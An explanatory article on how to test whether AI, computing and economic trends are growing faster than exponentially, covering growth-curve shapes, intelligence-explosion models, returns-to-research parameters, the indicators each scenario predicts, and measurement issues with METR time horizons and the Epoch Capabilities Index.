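# Testing whether AI, computing and economic trends are growing faster than exponentially

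## Exponential, faster-than-exponential and explosive growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every equal interval of time. Many measures of computing have long grown at least roughly exponentially. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. For the largest AI models, training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has risen about fourfold a year over the last decade.

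Some writers on AI expect this steadiness to end. They argue that once AI systems do enough of the work of building better AI systems, progress would feed on itself, and AI capability, computing power or economic output would grow faster than any fixed exponential. Data can help test this claim because it is about the shape of a curve. But the test needs more precise terms than everyday speech, where "exponential" means little more than "fast".

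### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic axes

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time. A town of 1,000 people that grows by 10 percent a year gains 100 people in the first year. When it has reached 10,000 it gains 1,000 in a year, and its growth rate is still 10 percent. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double. In exponential growth both numbers stay constant, and either one fixes the other. Write A₀ for the starting value and k for the growth rate, and let growth compound continuously:

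A(t) = A₀ × e^(kt), with doubling time = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.69 / k

A quantity growing at 10 percent a year doubles every 6.9 years. One growing 1.5-fold a year doubles about every 20 months, and one growing fourfold a year doubles every six months. All three growth rates are equally exponential.

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula above shows what this does to an exponential:

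ln A(t) = ln A₀ + kt

The right-hand side is a straight line in t whose slope is the growth rate, so a faster exponential is a steeper line. Any bend in the line means the growth rate has changed, which is why almost everyone looking for acceleration uses logarithmic plots.

A logarithmic axis is also practical when values span a very wide range. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) charts the cost of a standard computation since the nineteenth century and estimates that it fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. His vertical axis covers sixteen powers of ten. On an ordinary axis, everything after the earliest machines would lie flat along the bottom.

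Ordinary axes also mislead in the other direction. A rising exponential drawn on one seems to crawl for years and then take off near the right-hand edge, whatever year the chart ends in. A steep recent stretch on an ordinary axis is therefore no evidence that the growth rate has increased.

### Shapes that leave the straight line

The mildest departure from a single exponential trend is a kink, a one-off change from one exponential rate to another. On a logarithmic axis, it appears as two straight segments that meet at a corner. A quantity that used to double every two years and now doubles every year is growing much faster, but its growth is still exponential.

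In a double exponential, the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially, and so does the growth rate. For example, in the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, taken at equal intervals, the power of two doubles at every step (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). On a logarithmic axis, a double exponential looks like an ordinary exponential on a linear axis. It keeps getting steeper forever but has a finite value at every date. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thought that the long-run data already showed this kind of growth.

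A hyperbola can grow without limit in a finite time. The formula 10/(10 − t), with t in years, starts at 1 and reaches 2 at year 5, 4 at year 7.5 and 8 at year 8.75. These doublings take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, each half as long as the last. The halving continues, and because 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to exactly 10, infinitely many doublings fit in before year 10. The curve passes 1,000 about four days before year 10 and a million about five minutes before it. The formula has no value at year 10 itself, where the curve has a vertical asymptote, a vertical line that it approaches but never crosses.

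In the example, the growth rate is always one tenth of the quantity's current size, so the quantity grows at 10 percent a year when it is 1, 20 percent when it is 2, and 80 percent when it is 8. Genewein and colleagues explain hyperbolic growth in this way, as growth whose rate increases with the quantity that is growing. Such growth is singular, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date if its formula held throughout. Doubling times in a double exponential also shrink towards zero, but not quickly enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time.

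The S-curve, by contrast, starts almost straight on a logarithmic axis, then bends downward and goes flat. In its standard version, the logistic curve, growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows as the quantity nears a ceiling. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) gives a physical reason to expect the growth of anything that uses up resources to slow eventually. Even a civilisation that spreads through space at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only as the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes that. Sandberg considers knowledge a less clear case, since it is not obvious that it has a ceiling or depends much on resources.

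The table compares these shapes, all starting at 1 with a growth rate of 10 percent a year. The kink raises the rate to 20 percent at year 5, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 5.

| Shape | Formula | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(0.1t) | 1.22 | 1.49 | 1.82 | 2.23 | 2.46 | 7.39 |
| Kink | e^(0.1t), then 20% a year from year 5 | 1.22 | 1.49 | 2.01 | 3.00 | 3.67 | 33.1 |
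| Double exponential | e^(e^(0.1t) − 1) | 1.25 | 1.64 | 2.28 | 3.41 | 4.30 | 595 |
| Hyperbola | 10/(10 − t) | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 10.0 | none |
| S-curve | 5/(1 + 4e^(−0.125t)) | 1.22 | 1.46 | 1.73 | 2.02 | 2.18 | 3.76 |

At year 4 the highest of the five curves is only about 14 percent above the lowest, and the S-curve is within about 2 percent of the exponential. Modest measurement error would hide differences that small, so anyone fitting a curve has to consider how much data is enough to tell them apart. By year 20 the five curves are far apart.

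"Superexponential" generally describes growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses a stricter definition: growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. Double exponential and hyperbolic growth both qualify, but a kink does not, because a steeper exponential will always overtake it. Past data can show that the doubling time has been shrinking so far, but not that growth will eventually overtake every exponential.

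A rising growth rate is also not enough to identify which superexponential curve a quantity follows. Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points every month, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²). This curve eventually exceeds every exponential, but it has no vertical asymptote, so it is not the hyperbola that the first few months could easily suggest. In the long run it falls behind even a double exponential.

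### Good's argument, and three meanings of "singularity"

The expectation that AI might produce curves like these goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

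The argument implies that systems would keep improving, but not how quickly. Ord points out that it tacitly relies on repetition, with each system building a better one. Which of the curves above would result depends on whether each round brings a larger improvement than the last and whether it takes less time, and Good's famous passage specifies neither.

Later writers often call the outcome "the singularity", a term that was in use before Good wrote. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Sandberg counts nine meanings of the term in the literature. Three of them matter for testing growth curves, and they are easy to confuse.

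In mathematics, a singularity of the kind at issue is the vertical asymptote in a formula, such as year 10 in the example above. Some writers on AI define the technological singularity in the same way. *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a paper from 2012, describes *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012)

 a scenario in which self-accelerating advances bring infinite progress in finite time. By Sandberg's count few people, if any, find literal infinite progress plausible. He complains that the name has nonetheless led readers to assume that everyone who uses it means infinity, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

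In writing about AI, the word usually means very rapid change, with or without an asymptote. Genewein and colleagues note that people apply it to the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, even an exponential one. "Intelligence explosion" is the better term for this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, define it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They contrast it with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of the last few years and judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level that would trigger it.

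That definition concerns speed and cause and does not require any particular growth curve. Suppose AI made AI research ten times faster and the speedup then stopped growing. Ord observes that the world would get a decade of progress every year with no change in the basic shape of the trajectory. If progress had been exponential before, a logarithmic plot would show only a kink.

Economists use "singularity" in a third sense. For Nordhaus, it is a boundary that information technology and AI might cross, after which economic growth rises sharply. AI could change rapidly without this happening, because an economy also needs labour, energy and materials, which cheaper computation does not supply by itself. Nordhaus cites the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in the same year as Good that computers would be able to do anything a man can do. Simon nevertheless expected a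 continuing rise in productivity that was "not greatly accelerated". Nordhaus thinks these two beliefs are hard to reconcile. But claims about what computers can do are separate from claims about economic growth, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

### Fitting a hyperbola without believing in infinity

It may seem odd to fit a curve that reaches infinity if hardly anyone expects growth to do so. Some economists object to such curves on principle. Sandberg quotes two who rule out any equation for the growth of knowledge that yields infinite knowledge in finite time, and he remarks that published growth models usually seem to avoid explosive growth through the choice of equations.

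Ord answers that no model has to hold forever. Exponential growth cannot continue without limit in a finite world either, yet biologists still use it to describe the early growth of a population. A hyperbola can likewise fit a stretch of history and then stop fitting. Ord adds that this stretch may be brief and still include enormous growth. In the worked example, if some limit takes over four days before year 10, the formula will already have correctly described a thousandfold increase.

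Human population is the standard historical case. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which is the rule behind 10/(10 − t). In his model, larger populations produce more inventors, and better technology supports more people. Growth departed from the hyperbola around the 1970s, before the curve reached infinity. The curve summarised a very long record and pointed to a feedback that might explain it, but it was useless for forecasting growth once that feedback weakened.

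So a good hyperbolic fit is evidence about the period it covers. Its asymptote is best read as a date by which something must have changed, but the fit alone doesn't show what will change or how much growth will come first. Genewein and colleagues expect that frictions would ordinarily turn such growth into an S-curve well before the asymptote, but they say nobody knows where those frictions begin for AI research done by AI.

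Anyone who claims that explosive growth is coming, or has already begun, must therefore answer three questions. What curve does the proposed mechanism predict, and for which quantity? What data could distinguish that curve from similar curves and show that AI was the cause? How accurate have earlier extrapolations of this kind proved to be?

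## What growth curve each explosion scenario predicts

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put Good's idea into equations in 1985, and Ord gives a simplified version. In it, AI systems do the research behind each doubling of computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, computing speed would reach infinity after four years.

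The original version is slower and depends on how much is spent on AI. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) tracks c, the size of a partly artificial community of computer scientists, and x, the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI.

dc/dt = R × x

growth rate of x = 0.173 × c

The first equation means that a dollar adds more artificial scientists when computing is cheap. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when there are more scientists. Solomonoff picked 0.173 so that a community of constant size 1 would double x every four years, roughly the pace he saw around him. R = 1 means that a year's budget buys, at starting prices, as much capacity as the whole human community has. In that case, c goes to infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about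 21.5. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that date, but he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar result with a simpler model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumes that each equal addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If computers add the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, the growth rate of speed is also proportional to speed, which is the rule behind the hyperbola 10/(10 − t).

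### The returns exponent

Moravec's equations and the four-year example are both cases of a more general formula, in which A is the level of the technology and k a constant:

rate of improvement = k × A^p

The returns exponent p describes how strongly the level of A affects how fast A grows. After A doubles, the next doubling requires twice as large an increase, but A is growing 2^p times as fast, so it takes 2/2^p = 2^(1−p) times as long as the last one. At p = 1 every doubling takes equally long, which is exponential growth. Doublings take longer and longer if p is below 1, while if p is above 1 their durations shrink by a constant factor, so the total time for all of them is finite. In the four-year example, p = 2 and each doubling takes half as long as the last.

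A feedback loop does not by itself put p above 1. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools, yet the computation a dollar buys grew roughly exponentially over those decades.

If p = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before, so a first doubling of 12 months is followed by doublings of 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on. These times add up to 12/(1 − 0.8706), which puts the asymptote at about 93 months. Every five doublings halve the time that remains. A is 32 times its starting level at month 46, a thousand times at month 70 and a million times at month 87. An exponential that doubles every 12 months would have grown about 15-fold by month 46, so after nearly four years the two curves differ by only a factor of about two.

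The date of the asymptote depends strongly on p. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the asymptote comes at 24 months for p = 2, 41 months for p = 1.5 and more than 29 years for p = 1.05. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for exponents above 1 and noticed that the asymptote moves later as p approaches 1 but disappears only when p is exactly 1.

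### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models of AI research mostly derive p from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. In the models of AI, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much an AI system gets done with a given amount of computing power. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, but if λ is 0.5, it increases progress by only 41 percent, because researchers get in each other's way or make the same discoveries. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

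If β is above zero, a constant number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. Technology can still grow exponentially if the number of researchers does, and Jones thought this had happened, with better technology supporting a larger population.

AI would change where the labour comes from. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many digital researchers. Research labour is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power available for research, and Jones's equation becomes:

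dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this has the form k × A^p with p = 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1. That ratio is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. (Ord's paper uses r for the exponent that is p here.) Each doubling of efficiency doubles the digital workforce. If r is above 1, doubling the research input yields more than one further doubling of efficiency, so the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

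The value of r determines whether doubling times shrink, but not how quickly. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, r is still 1.5 but p is 1.3, and the asymptote in the example moves from 93 months to 64.

The parameter r is useful partly because researchers can estimate it from history. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that when growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Instead of assuming that p is constant, they use an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when the level rises by 1 percent. Growth speeds up as long as the elasticity is above 1, but the elasticity may later fall below 1 if people, data or computing power become scarce.

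These models treat AI progress as growth in the number of researchers. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" because the digital researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's best-known researchers. It therefore adds a second channel, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Solomonoff had a similar worry. In an afterthought to his article, he guessed that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they know, while separate scientists have to talk to each other.

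A model that includes only efficiency gains could predict growth that is too fast or too slow. If numbers cannot replace ability, it may overestimate what a larger digital workforce would achieve. If AI researchers also become cleverer, it leaves out a source of acceleration. Ord leans towards treating the model as a lower bound.

### Why superexponential growth need not be singular

If p is constant, any growth faster than exponential reaches a vertical asymptote. Ord's main results, from August 2026, show that this comes from the choice of formula. If the rate of improvement is A × log A, A grows as a double exponential, which is finite at every date. This rate grows faster than A but eventually more slowly than any power of A above 1. Moravec found nearly the same equation in 2003 and saw that squaring the logarithm brings the asymptote back. Ord suggests that the A × log A rate could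 arise if the number of AI researchers is proportional to A and each contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from. But he thinks this would happen only under narrow conditions, which a little duplicated effort would rule out.

Ord's argument about time matters more. The equations so far assume continuous feedback, in which every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, developers design, train and test a system before they use it to help build another. The generation time is the length of one full round of this process.

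When p = 2, each round adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each round takes a year, growth is double exponential in the long run, but the curve has no vertical asymptote. The continuous version of the rule would reach infinity at the end of the first year.

Ord proves that singular growth requires the generation times to add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the level to eventually pass every bound. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … years meet the first requirement, but 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years do not, because their sum grows without limit even though they also shrink towards zero. Larger improvements in each round cannot make up for an infinite total, but if the total is finite, even rounds that each add the same small amount will produce an asymptote.

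A shrinking doubling time does not distinguish singular growth from other faster-than-exponential growth. Doubling time depends on both the length of a round and the gain per round, so a one-second loop that doubles its input has the same doubling time as a two-second loop that quadruples it. If the gain per round grows quickly enough, doubling times can approach zero even when the rounds never get shorter. A series of capability scores therefore cannot show whether rounds are getting shorter or gains are getting larger. Developers would have to disclose how long their rounds take, and Ord suggests that governments could require this of the leading companies.

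He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Improving how the model is trained from scratch takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades.

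If the generation time has a floor and each round improves A by the same proportion, Ord expects the curve to pass through four phases. At first, human research produces exponential growth. Then AI shortens the rounds, and growth becomes superexponential. When the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, the technology approaches some ceiling and the curve flattens.

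For example, suppose that each round doubles A, that the first round takes 12 months, and that each later round takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Without a floor, the curve would have an asymptote at month 120. With a floor of one month, the curve is the same for the first 24 rounds, or about 110 months, by which time A has grown almost 17-million-fold. After that, A doubles every month. Data from those 110 months could not distinguish the two curves.

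Ord argues more generally that returns measured over a finite range cannot show whether growth will become singular, because that depends on what happens over the whole range still to come. He would count a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. How the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time could still fall also matter.

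Acceleration can also end because AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" of this kind. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing power at all, overall efficiency only doubles. A plot of efficiency would rise steeply for a while, then return to the slower pace at which the other process improves.

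### A dangerous speed-up can be a kink

A lasting tenfold speed-up of AI research would leave only a kink on a logarithmic plot, but it would still bring very rapid change. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models has been doubling about every six months. At ten times that rate, it would double every 18 days and increase a millionfold in a year.

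Ord explains that this would be dangerous because AI capabilities would probably speed up more than safety research and public deliberation. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a far larger lead in capability.

Some forecasts are of this bounded kind. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the most likely outcome was three years of AI progress in one year, and that as many as ten were possible. A test only for superexponential growth could miss such an acceleration completely, so a negative result would not be reassuring.

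### Which indicators would bend

What a statistician should plot depends on how much of AI production the feedback loop includes. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, an Oxford research institute, distinguish three loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI improves AI software; in the second, it improves chip technology; in the third, AI and robots produce more chips. An explosion could run on software alone, on software and chip technology, or on all three.

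Forethought's analysis of the software-only case assumes a constant amount of hardware to test whether software alone could drive an explosion. In practice companies would keep buying chips, so transistor density, chip prices and training compute would continue on their existing trends. The acceleration would appear in software efficiency, which researchers measure by how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and in what the best models can do. Forethought warns that measures based on computing power would quickly become outdated in such an explosion. Compute growth that stays on trend is therefore no evidence against one.

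The growth rate of software progress would probably jump at full automation even if p were below 1. Forethought expects that companies could soon run far more digital researchers than there are leading human ones. With p below 1, the growth rate would decline after the jump as ideas got harder to find. The early part of this curve is easy to mistake for the start of an explosion, and only later doubling times would let observers tell the two apart.

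A software explosion could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help to improve algorithms from those that matter to the wider economy. AI might improve quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as optimising code and parts of mathematics, and much more slowly on others. Software efficiency and some test scores would then rise faster than their past trends, while broader capability and economic output would stay on theirs.

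If AI also took over chip design and the development of manufacturing processes, transistor density and computing power per dollar would grow faster than exponentially too. Solomonoff and Moravec described this loop. Its generation times are much longer than those of software, because someone has to build and equip a factory before a new process yields any chips. Faster-than-exponential growth should therefore begin later, and the minimum generation time should limit it sooner. If chip production also became part of the loop, the total stock of computing power would grow faster than exponentially as well, even if each chip improved no faster than before.

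Producing chips on that scale takes factories, power stations, mines and the machines that build them. A loop that automated all of these would be an explosion of physical industry, and it would have to show up in energy use and economic output. An explosion that starts in software would therefore show up in output last, but output is the only one of these indicators that directly measures its effect on the whole economy.

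Revenue from AI complicates this order. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which in turn improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that such a loop could sustain acceleration through computing power or data alone, without AI doing any research. They add that it can work inside a single company long before it affects a national economy. Training compute could therefore accelerate because budgets are rising, while density and price stay on trend.

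### Are the growth assumptions plausible?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that none of these curves has enough support. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good reason to expect growth to keep accelerating from there until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his targets is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence takes 7.5 months to double for the first time, is a thousand times higher by month 17.9, and grows without bound as month 18 approaches. Thorstad argues that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence.

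He has four further reasons for doubt. Ideas get harder to find. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks slow a whole process to the pace of its slowest part. Physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms, eventually stop any one line of improvement. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

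The models above already include the first of these four reasons as β, and Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion take it into account. His claim is about what a fixed amount of research yields, but in a feedback loop the amount of research grows, so the outcome depends on how β compares with λ. For example, he cites an eighteen-fold drop in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014. Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, while an eighteen-fold rise in research effort is only about four doublings. That is roughly five doublings of density per doubling of effort, well above the threshold of one. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with p above 1. This doesn't show that a chip explosion is likely, since the extra effort included vast amounts of capital that digital researchers could not supply just by thinking faster.

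To address the physical obstacles, Forethought argues that software can improve on existing hardware. This avoids the wait for new factories, but research still needs computing power for experiments, and training each new model still takes months. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms also shorten experiments and training runs, but Ord's floor on the generation time limits this speedup.

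Thorstad is right about bottlenecks, but his point bears more on the shape of the curve than on the size of the change. In his example, a process in which nine tenths of the work can speed up and one tenth cannot ends up at most ten times faster. That limit rules out an asymptote but still allows a kink of the size Ord considers dangerous. The gains in chess and Go look linear partly because of the scale used. The usual player rating is logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning.

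The critic and the modellers agree that limited data cannot establish the shape of the growth curve. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in the systems people design, citing the gap between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this example is a single point on a curve, from a time when most of the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Ord's result is that even data from a long stretch of the curve would not be enough to establish its shape.

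Thorstad's case is therefore strong against confident predictions of hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude. It is much weaker against a limited superexponential phase or a large one-off speed-up, because those scenarios assume far less. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation for 2026 puts the feedback below the level at which acceleration would sustain itself, though rising. That result is also compatible with either outcome.

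The table sets out what each scenario predicts for the indicators.

| Scenario | What bends | What stays on trend | Predicted shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up of AI research | Software efficiency, AI capability | Chip density and price | Kink |
| Software only, p below 1 | Software efficiency, AI capability | Chip density and price, training compute | Sudden jump in the growth rate, then a gradual decline |
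| Software only, p above 1 | Software efficiency, AI capability | Chip density and price, training compute | Superexponential, then a faster exponential once rounds reach their minimum length, then a plateau |
| Narrow software explosion | Software efficiency, scores on tasks with checkable answers | Broader capability, economic output | As in the row above, but only on the narrow measures |
| Revenue from AI pays for more chips | Spending, training compute, AI capability | Chip density and price | Kink, or superexponential if the loop is strong enough |
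| Software and chip technology | The software indicators, then chip density and computation per dollar | Number of chip factories, most of economic output | Later bend in the hardware series, with an earlier return to exponential growth |
| Software, chips and physical industry | All of the above, then total computing power, energy use and economic output | None of these series in the long run | Superexponential output until energy, materials or building times set a limit |

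## Choosing an indicator and its scale

Before fitting a curve to any of these indicators, a researcher has to decide what scale to use, which models or machines to include, and how high the measurement can go before it becomes unreliable. Each of these choices can create or hide a bend in the data.

### Natural units and arbitrary ones

Calculating a growth rate means dividing one amount by another, so the quantity needs a true zero and units of constant size. Training compute has both, so a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP uses twice as many operations as a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Transistors per square millimetre and dollars also have natural units, although economists must correct dollars for inflation while the goods people buy keep changing. Temperature in Celsius has equal steps but no true zero, since 0°C is the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

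A test score has a true zero and equal steps as a count of correct answers, but it may have neither as a measure of ability. The last ten questions can be far harder than the first ten, and someone who scores zero may still know something about the subject.

Chess shows how the choice of scale can change the shape of a trend. In the Elo rating system, a 400-point lead gives a player 10 to 1 odds of winning. Suppose a program gains 100 points a year and starts level with an opponent who never improves. Ignoring draws, its odds of winning are 1 to 1 at first, 10 to 1 after four years and 100 to 1 after eight. Its progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds, which double about every 14 months. Its share of games won rises from 50 percent to 91 percent and then 99 percent, following the upper half of an S-curve. Ord concludes from chess that overall measures of AI have the same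 problem, since progress can be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another.

Odds can be a poor scale for skill, even though they have a true zero. Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that the best chess programs never lose to people, so by this measure they would be infinitely better at chess, which most of us would hesitate to say. The programs win largely because they avoid the clear mistakes that lose games, and avoiding mistakes is only one part of playing well.

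### Which tests survive a change of scale

Ord examines how replacing a measure with its logarithm affects the tests for faster-than-exponential growth. The logarithm of a double exponential is roughly an ordinary exponential, so two researchers could study the same systems and disagree about whether growth is superexponential only because one of them took logarithms.

The test for singular growth depends less on the choice of scale. If A grows without bound as some date approaches, log A does too, so both curves have a vertical asymptote at that date. Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without bound unless the other does, so singular growth in one implies singular growth in the other. A measure with a maximum, such as a percentage, is not similar to one without a maximum.

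The logarithm of a hyperbola has the same asymptote as the hyperbola itself, but in practice nobody plotting the logarithm would notice it in time. With t in years, the hyperbola 10/(10 − t) reaches a million about five minutes before its asymptote, when its natural logarithm is only 13.8.

A sudden change in slope also remains visible after any smooth change of scale. Rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after that moment by the same factor, so if the slope doubles on one scale, it doubles on the other. Some choice of scale will always straighten a gradual bend, so sudden changes in slope are better evidence than slow curvature, as long as the measuring instrument did not change at the same moment.

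### How the time horizon works

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives capability a natural unit by borrowing one from human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do them. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. If there is no reliable human time, an expert usually estimates one. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates. Its equation can be written as:

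probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty in human hours, not how long a model can work alone. When models succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

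A rising slope on a logarithmic plot of the horizon would mean superexponential growth in hours.

Some of the trend's exponential shape comes from the choice of unit. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's whole set of tasks, so steady gains in the raw score become exponential growth in hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, goes further and suggests that the exponential follows almost automatically from the S-shaped curve METR fits to each model. A METR employee replied in the comments that a quite different curve gives the same trend. On that account, the exponential comes partly from AI progress, because raw scores have risen at a roughly constant pace, and partly from how METR assembled its tasks, whose lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

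Errors that affect all tasks equally do little harm. Faster professionals, for example, would have shortened every task by a similar factor, which lowers the trend line without changing its slope. Errors that grow with task length are worse. In a note for METR, one of the original time-horizon study's main authors reports a colleague's warning that human completion times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

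### Why an infinite horizon would not mean infinite intelligence

The same note mentions "a good argument" that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, and that the horizon must therefore eventually grow superexponentially. Ord accepts that the horizon could reach infinity but thinks this would mean much less than it seems to. He compares the horizon to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how reliable machines are.

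Suppose a system makes a mistake in 10 percent of working hours, and the rate falls by one percentage point every year. The average time between mistakes is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours in year 5, 100 hours in year 9 and infinite in year 10. This is the hyperbola from the earlier example multiplied by ten. Yet the error rate fell in a straight line, and its final drop to zero was no larger than the drop in any other year.

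Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity produced by the way something is measured. A system with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's set with perfect reliability, however long they are. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might do much harder tasks with far less computing power. It's also hard to see why a longer horizon would by itself shorten the generation time, which has to fall towards zero for an explosion to be singular.

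The tasks cover a narrow range. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A system could have an infinite horizon on one set of tasks and a finite one on another.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The method is that of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that every model has a single capability C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

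score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A large α means scores climb from near zero to near 100 percent over a narrow range of capability. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but enough models shared benchmarks to place them all on one scale, much as two chess players who have never played each other can be compared through shared opponents.

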